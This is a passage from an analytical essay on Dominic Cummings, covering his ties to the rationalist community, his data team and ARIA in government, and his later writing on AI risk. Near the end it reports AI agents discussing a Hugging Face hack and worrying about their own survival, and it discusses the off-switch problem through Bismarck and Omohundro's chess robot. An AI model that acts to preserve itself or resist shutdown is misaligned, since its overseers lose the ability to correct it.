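Leslie came closest to the subject of AI risk. On Johnson's first day in Downing Street, a photographer caught Cummings in an OpenAI T-shirt. Leslie explained that the company wanted AI to be a creative force instead of the destructive one that some people feared. He then asked whether Cummings would be creative or destructive, since he had broken plenty of things but had yet to show that he could build any. Leslie used the fear of AI only as a comparison, although Cummings had written less than five months earlier that AGI might destroy everything.

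Lambert had the best access, speaking to former colleagues, a headmaster, both of Cummings's parents and his uncle, the retired appeal judge John Laws. He concluded that Cummings wanted to find a method for politics that, like Newton's calculus, would let ordinary people get results once open only to geniuses. Lambert also cited Bismarck, who showed what one brilliant operator could do, and Monnet, a founder of what became the European Union, who had kept a plan ready for the next crisis. Watt's sources compared Cummings to Lenin instead. When a senior Conservative complained about Cummings's behaviour during the referendum, Michael Gove explained that "he's a Leninist".

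Dixon noticed a tension in Cummings's thinking. Cummings admired science and markets because they correct their own mistakes without wise leaders at the top. He also complained that they do not direct the ablest people towards the biggest problems, and he wanted new institutions that would foresee disasters. Bostrom had made a related argument in 2002, that markets would provide too little protection against existential risks. Dixon does not suggest that Cummings took his version from Bostrom, and the argument is common in economics.

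The Dublin Review of Books stressed Wilson's *Consilience*, which argues for joining the sciences and humanities into one body of knowledge. It compared Cummings to H. G. Wells, who had imagined a world state run by a trained caste called the Samurai. It also noted that the historian Stefan Collini had likened the education essay to Machiavelli's *The Prince*.

The omissions are only weak evidence. Political writers wanted to know how Cummings won and how he treated people, and his interest in Bismarck explains more about that than his interest in Yudkowsky. They also had to read a lot of his blog before they reached anything about AGI. One LessWrong member thought the link went unnoticed because even educated British people would not recognise the community, and considered it lucky that Cummings was "such a bad writer" that nobody read him. The interviews are harder to explain away, because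 none of the friends and colleagues whom Lambert and Watt quoted mentioned rationalists or AI risk. Cummings may have kept the interest for his blog, or the journalists may have cut any mention of it, but it does not seem to have been what people noticed about working with him.

### The "rationalist right"

Stephen Bush made the clearest claim in the other direction in July 2021, eight months after Cummings left Downing Street. Writing in the New Statesman after the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg interviewed Cummings, Bush said a distinct set of ideas lay behind Cummings's project. He called this tradition the "rationalist right", or what Slate Star Codex had called the grey tribe. He said most of the people Cummings helped bring in belonged to it, and that the achievements of Cummings's time in Downing Street largely came from their thinking.

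Alexander had introduced the grey tribe in 2014 as a small group outside America's conservative "red" and liberal "blue" tribes. Its typical members were libertarian atheists who were keen on new technology and read a lot of blogs. Cummings likes technology and blogs, but he is not much of a libertarian. He wrote in praise of low taxes and light regulation in 2004, but before the referendum Lambert found him saying that his campaign was "very much not" about a smaller state, and soon afterwards that Britain should have jailed bankers. The Dublin Review of Books said he believed in interventionist government.

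Bush named none of the recruits he had in mind, so readers could not check what any of them believed. He also said that what rationalists think "need not overly concern us", which is odd if their ideas supposedly drove a government. His one example of an achievement was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds ambitious science, and he said everybody who cares about innovation wanted something like it. Cummings had been writing about its American model, ARPA, for years, so the agency is poor evidence of a debt to Alexander or Yudkowsky.

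Cummings put a LessWrong writer at the top of a job advertisement, so he clearly knew at least some of the rationalist community's work. But Bush gave no names or examples to support the larger claim that rationalists supplied most of the recruits and most of the ideas.

### What rationalists made of him

The most enthusiastic description of Cummings on LessWrong came from a commenter discussing the June 2019 post about Seeing Rooms. The commenter called the British government's most important strategist "a straight-up rationalist" and cited the post on AGI safety as an example. That post shows that Cummings took Yudkowsky's warnings seriously, but this doesn't by itself make him a rationalist, since plenty of computer scientists worry about AI without sharing the community's habits of thought.

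Part of the disagreement was about the word "rationality", which Yudkowsky used both for forming accurate beliefs and for achieving your goals. Cummings looked impressive in the second sense. One defender argued that he had beaten the parties, the media and big business with a precise campaign that worked out how to persuade a majority to accept a radical change. The defender wrote that the techniques would be the same in a campaign for a basic income or free universities. The defender also wrongly credited him with getting the referendum onto the ballot, which David Cameron had promised before Vote Leave existed. Another member asked how much of the victory was Cummings's work, since his own account would naturally give him as much credit as possible.

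Other forum members rejected the comparison with a basic income. One wrote that it is easier to burn down a building than to construct one, so people should wait to see what kind of change this was. Another argued that a campaign to leave the EU in any form can succeed by stirring up suspicion and fear. A basic income has no obvious enemy to campaign against, the member said, and a badly designed one might bankrupt the country, so its supporters have to win consent for a particular version. The same member doubted that Cummings cared enough about the harm his methods did, and so doubted that people who did care should copy them. The argument about design is stronger than the one about motives, because nobody on the forum was in a good position to judge his motives.

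Cummings does worse on accurate beliefs, at least when the beliefs are those of voters. Vote Leave told them that Britain could not stop Turkey joining the EU, which BBC News calls untrue. It also campaigned heavily on the claim that Britain sent £350 million a week to Brussels, a figure that left out the rebate. Leslie was in the audience in 2017 when somebody asked Cummings whether the promise to spend that money on the NHS was dishonest. Cummings answered, rather sheepishly, that the promise had seemed credible because he expected Johnson to be prime minister soon, which defends the promise but not the figure. In another LessWrong discussion, a member suggested that people who use their brainpower to win, without helping others do the same, might be rationalists "but not our kind of rationalists".

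After Cummings left office, Harmer, another LessWrong member, called him only "rationalist-adjacent" and a LessWrong reader. This fits the evidence better, because Cummings had quoted an interview from the site in 2019 and credited the site by name in 2020. Someone in the effective altruists' thread also claimed that he had posted there, which would be a closer connection, but gave no link.

During the pandemic, some rationalists found the association with Cummings a nuisance. One LessWrong member wrote that British friends now answered anything about the community's way of thinking with "but Dominic Cummings", and that this had happened three times in a few days. On one occasion, the member had shared a job advertisement for a project manager to work on epidemic forecasts at Bostrom's institute. A critic replied that Cummings had already tried "a Less Wrong approach to policy making", that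 Britain's death rate was terrible, and that hoping to be rescued by mavericks was lethal.

The critic reasonably worried about clever outsiders overruling people with experience. But the reply named no decision that Cummings had taken on LessWrong's advice, and a high death rate can't show which of a government's many advisers was at fault. Another member guessed that Cummings had pushed the government's scientific advisers towards an earlier lockdown, then weakened it through his hypocrisy. That was also speculation, as the member admitted. If it was right, the damage came from how Cummings behaved during lockdown, which he hadn't learned from LessWrong.

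## What he did in office and has written about AI since

On the Sunday before Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019, he visited Cummings at home and asked for his help with Brexit. Cummings agreed on four conditions, which he later listed for MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *A new UK research funding agency* (2021). Johnson had to be serious about getting Brexit done, double the science budget, create something like ARPA and support Cummings in changing how Whitehall worked. None of the conditions concerned AI safety. Johnson said "Deal". Nobody else was in the room, but the conditions fit what Cummings went on to do. Cummings (2023) similarly wrote that he took the job for the chance to "improve science, defence, Whitehall and more".

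### The data team

Cummings wanted the prime minister to have technical staff. At an event in Oxford in November 2024, he said he started building a team in January 2020, before the pandemic (City Journal published an edited version of his remarks). He hired people from physics, data science and AI, who sat 30 metres from the prime minister. The team's official page, 10DS's *10 Data Science*, dates the team to mid-2020. Its founding director, Laura Gilbert, started that September, according to OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. The January and mid-2020 dates can both be right, because Cummings was hiring before the unit formally existed.

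The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) drew on interviews with 17 contractors, former government employees and members of his team. They described a plan to monitor departments in real time, so the prime minister could see which ones were underperforming. This would have taken power from the Treasury, which watches departments mainly through their budgets. Cummings reportedly also wanted to get rid of permanent secretaries, the officials who head departments, and cut the cabinet from 22 members to six or seven.

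In December, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism judged in *What now for Downing Street’s data revolution?* (2020) that Cummings had failed, though it accepted that some of the work he had begun was continuing. Number 10 had months of warning that the contact-tracing service relied on Excel before the service temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because of it. When Johnson wanted NHS performance data sent straight to Downing Street, the head of the NHS is said to have resisted, and Number 10 got a simplified version. These failures count against Cummings's larger plan more than against the data team, which had barely started.

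Cummings said in Oxford that Keir Starmer had approved the team's destruction on his first day in office, and that its members were being pushed out. Other evidence suggests that the team survived. Two months after Starmer took office, a minister described its work to Parliament in the present tense (Gould, *10 Downing Street*, 2024). Gilbert left in January 2025, but later that year Sylvester reported in the *Observer* that the first of twenty outside experts was about to join. The government may have changed its mind, or Cummings may have overstated what Starmer approved.

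Gould said the team builds predictive models, advises on the evidence for policies and tracks whether departments deliver them. Cummings didn't need the rationalists to come up with this work, though they would probably approve of it. The Institute for Government's *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves* connected the team to his long-standing enthusiasm for data. He had taken the idea of live data in the room from Nielsen and Victor. The team's remit did not cover the dangers of AI.

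### ARIA

The research agency took longer. The government announced it in October 2019, and Cummings returned to it after the December election, but the pandemic delayed it. In autumn 2020 the Treasury suddenly argued that the agency did not need its own law. The bill to create the £800 million Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came out in March 2021, after Cummings had left. In *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding*, Kernohan called the agency Cummings's life's work and suggested that he had wanted Brexit partly to escape EU procurement rules. Cummings told MPs that the agency wasn't his idea, because leading scientists had been recommending it for decades.

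His model was the ARPA of the 1960s. His favourite example was J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined personal computers networked across the world and funded people to build them. By Cummings's figures, a few hundred million dollars over 15 years led to technologies worth tens of trillions. An agency seeking such results has to expect most of its projects to fail, and he guessed that about a third might succeed brilliantly. He wanted a director, at most four trustees and no ministers involved in spending decisions.

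MPs liked the money more than the plan, which they called "a brand in search of a product" (Dunton, 2021, *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is 'brand in search of a product'*). When Cummings gave evidence, one MP asked how five people would avoid being fooled by cranks. He said the five had to be picked very carefully. This is a weak safeguard, especially since he also reported that ARPA veterans thought great funders were rarer than Nobel laureates.

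ARPA belonged to the Pentagon, but Cummings didn't want ARIA to focus on defence. He also wanted to keep "buzzwords like AI" out of its mission. He mentioned DeepMind only to say that its co-founder Demis Hassabis had to go to California for money Britain should have offered him. The disaster he thought ARIA might help prevent was another pandemic. His proposed mission was to accelerate scientific discovery "far beyond what is currently normal". Someone working mainly from Bostrom's arguments would probably have asked what the agency should do about discoveries too dangerous to accelerate.

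ARIA later funded work on AI safety through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which develops mathematical methods for gaining assurance about AI systems and has shifted towards cybersecurity as models have improved. The mathematical approach is close to Omohundro's plan for systems that are proved safe, which Cummings recommended in 2019. But Cummings had told MPs that his views on what to fund had no real value and that he would refuse a job at the agency, so the programme is better evidence of what ARIA's staff cared about than of his own priorities.

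### AGI safety in Downing Street

There is no record of Cummings taking any step on AGI safety while in office. The nearest thing is the OpenAI T-shirt, which he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 he wore to make the point that people should be paying attention to AI. He said this seemed "extremely eccentric" at the time.

He did more about other dangers. He told Patel that he spent a lot of 2020 in bunkers, without phones, asking officials about nuclear weapons. He concluded that they had neglected safety for years and that the official accounts left out tens of billions of pounds of future costs. That summer he called a meeting on biosecurity and brought a young neuroscientist without saying who he was. Officials assured Cummings that various dangerous techniques were impossible or ten years away. The neuroscientist then said he had done nearly all of them himself in the lab in the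 past two or three years.

The pandemic explains only some of the neglect of AGI. In January 2020 Johnson had a new majority and Covid had not yet taken over, but Cummings told MPs that he mainly worked on science funding that month. Other people's accounts from 2019 suggest similar priorities. In *A day out at 10 Downing Street*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop, writing as deevybee (2019), welcomed his plans for mathematics but found no sense of urgency when she asked about climate research. His friend Steve Hsu told Times Higher Education (*Dominic Cummings’ science obsession*, 2019) that Cummings dreamed of making Britain a world leader in science and "the Silicon Valley of Europe".

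### A plan for America

In 2021 Cummings asked Silicon Valley to help replace much of the American government. According to The Week's *Why Dominic Cummings wants to thwart a Donald Trump comeback*, he thought £1.5 million to £2 million could pay to find and support a candidate able to beat Trump in the Republican primaries and then beat the Democrats. The new president would abolish the Pentagon and much of the federal bureaucracy. Cummings named Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt as rare presidents who had really controlled the government.

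Many LessWrong readers agreed with Cummings about the problem but not about his solution. One objected that startups do well as a group because most of them fail and the better ones survive, so a president who replaced the Pentagon with one new organisation would probably get a failure. This reader understood Cummings to think that the Pentagon was so bad that its successor didn't have to be good. The reader replied that this underestimated how much worse things could get, since some of what the Pentagon does is essential to survival.

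Another reader asked why someone who thought recent leaders were useless wanted to give them more power. A defender answered that leaders might be useless because they had so little control, and that voters could learn from bad policies only if someone carried them out. This is a reasonable argument for letting election winners govern. It is a weaker argument for abolishing institutions, because voters can remove a president but can't quickly rebuild a defence department.

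Cummings warned his supporters that the media would call a government that really governed "proto-fascist". The most worrying objection came from a third reader, who believed that Cummings didn't want an authoritarian government but thought such a campaign would attract people who did. If the plan went wrong, it might produce a government that nobody could correct, which is worse than stagnation.

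Cummings had wanted to keep Trump out of office, but after Trump won in 2024, Cummings looked to people around the president. He could "easily imagine" Elon Musk and other technology leaders running a new industrial strategy, though he was unsure how the experiment would go.

### Bismarck and the off switch

Cummings's most original use of AI risk ideas since leaving office is to apply the alignment problem to the career of Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian statesman who unified Germany. He told Patel that he had been studying Bismarck while having many conversations about alignment, and that Bismarck's career looked to him like an example of the problem. Bismarck was much more able than his rivals and treated attempts to constrain him as attacks. When people set the intelligence services on him, he took over the services and used them for blackmail. People across Europe eventually wrote letters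 that amounted to "switch it off", but nobody was able to do so for years.

The Kaiser finally dismissed Bismarck, and Cummings thinks things immediately began to go wrong for Germany. Patel suggested, and Cummings agreed, that Bismarck had built a system of alliances nobody else understood, so removing him was like shutting down an AI without knowing what it had been holding together. The comparison makes the off switch problem vivid, but Cummings describes Bismarck as defining success by his own power, while Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even though power is not its goal.

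Cummings returned to the subject this spring in *#1 AI models, power, politics, and performance* (Cummings, 2026). He gave AI models his roughly 400-page chronology of Bismarck's life and set them tasks such as checking its facts, analysing Austria's mistakes and applying Bismarck's diplomacy to Ukraine. In one experiment, he asked them about the comparison with controlling AI. He chose Bismarck because he knew the material well enough to judge the answers. He concluded that a paid version of Opus or GPT would be more useful than about 99% of MPs, though he tested only the models. He also expects cheap political research to make very small teams much more powerful, and says he can already see this in projects he is working on.

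### Whether governments can cope

By 2024 Cummings doubted that existing states could handle AI at all. In Oxford he compared it with gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. He thought governments had regulated this research disastrously before Covid and learned nothing afterwards. Because he considered the problem almost trivially simple compared with AI, he argued that they would fail to manage AI too.

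His own record is a partial counterexample, because it shows that the state could act when somebody at the top insisted. He had told Patel how the prime minister freed Britain's vaccine taskforce from procurement and hiring rules in 2020 so that it could move quickly. Cummings would reply that the state then more or less closed the taskforce down, and that no prime minister can give every problem this sort of attention.

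The physicist Shivaji Sondhi also asked him about an argument from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They argued that America should race ahead of China, gain perhaps two years' lead in AI and then negotiate from strength. With superintelligent systems doing the research, a two-year lead might be worth twenty or fifty years. Cummings called Aschenbrenner a thousand times smarter than himself but thought the plan ignored how China would react. He said a government that expected a rival to make all its weapons irrelevant would take extreme measures before that happened. Both sides would have nuclear weapons, and they would have perhaps twenty minutes to decide what to do, without knowing whether the other side still controlled its own AI.

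In 2019 Cummings predicted that frightened American politicians would spend heavily on an AI race. By 2024 he was arguing against one, and he thought the America that had run the Manhattan Project and Apollo no longer existed. He had also told Patel that British spies should find out who was running China's secret AI projects. This is consistent with opposing a race, since better information might prevent some of the miscalculations he feared.

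In a profile quoted in LinkMachineGo's *The latest from Dominic Cummings' bunker* (2025), Cummings compares the present to the 1840s, with AI and biological engineering about to "smash into all our lives". By then he was talking more about what AGI would do to governments than about when it might come.

### "AI and power"

*AI and power* (Cummings, 2026), published on 30 October 2026, is Cummings's longest recent statement on AI. It describes a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he talked to people in and around the AI companies. He started it as a short post on the plane home, and it grew into a long collection of notes, including things he would try if he worked in the White House or at a leading AI company.

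His immediate evidence was the hundreds of mathematical solutions OpenAI had posted on 6 October, many of them to important open problems. Cummings concluded that machines now generate better-than-human ideas in mathematics, physics and computer science. He was also furious that the main newspapers and the BBC had hardly noticed, and that many experts had still been laughing about AI's "hallucinations" over the summer. In 2019 he had said he couldn't judge between experts who disagreed about AGI, but he now thinks most of the political, academic and media elite got it badly wrong.

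This is why he praises Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom many rationalists read, as "more right than the experts on AI since long ago". The passage he quotes honours the "fanatics" who believed in the technology and shames their critics. So he is praising Gwern for foreseeing how far AI would advance, not for showing that it will be dangerous. Four of the essay's ten opening quotations come from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and one comes from the von Neumann essay on Cummings's 2019 reading list. None is from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Alexander.

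Another quotation comes from a discussion between AI agents about a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It includes talk of sacrificing themselves for the group and worry about their survival. Cummings had opened his 2019 post with Omohundro's warning, illustrated by a thought experiment about a chess robot, that machines would try to protect themselves. The agents' words don't prove that they have such a drive, because models also imitate what people have written about AI, but Cummings could now quote real systems discussing the subject.

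The subtitle, "Greek myths are truer than 'rationalism'", may be aimed at something broader than the rationalist community, though it looks like a rejection of it. Cummings also quotes Dostoevsky's line that the one thing nobody can say about world history is that it is rational. In 2017 he had used "rationalists" as a sneer at Cameron and Osborne, who had nothing to do with LessWrong. He also praises Gwern under the same subtitle, which would be odd if he meant to dismiss the whole community.

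He thinks AI will cause more destruction than optimists expect, and that attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate it will probably do more harm than good. He hopes AI will speed up regime change, because he thinks those regimes are driving their countries towards violence and war. The free part of the essay ends as he turns to the politics of people who want AI stopped. He says he sympathises with people who are very hostile to each other, and calls his own views "highly incoherent".

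These points are less contradictory than he suggests, since someone can expect a disaster and also expect governments to make it worse. The points also fit much of what he wrote in 2019, when he wanted a new global institution because he didn't trust the existing ones.

The larger change is that in 2026 he hopes AI will help to change politics, whereas in 2019 he thought people had to change politics so that somebody could deal with AGI safely. This is a riskier hope, because the old regimes still control the nuclear weapons. In Oxford he had warned that confusion over who was in charge could start a war, and governments that are losing control while AI spreads through their armed forces would create a lot of that confusion.
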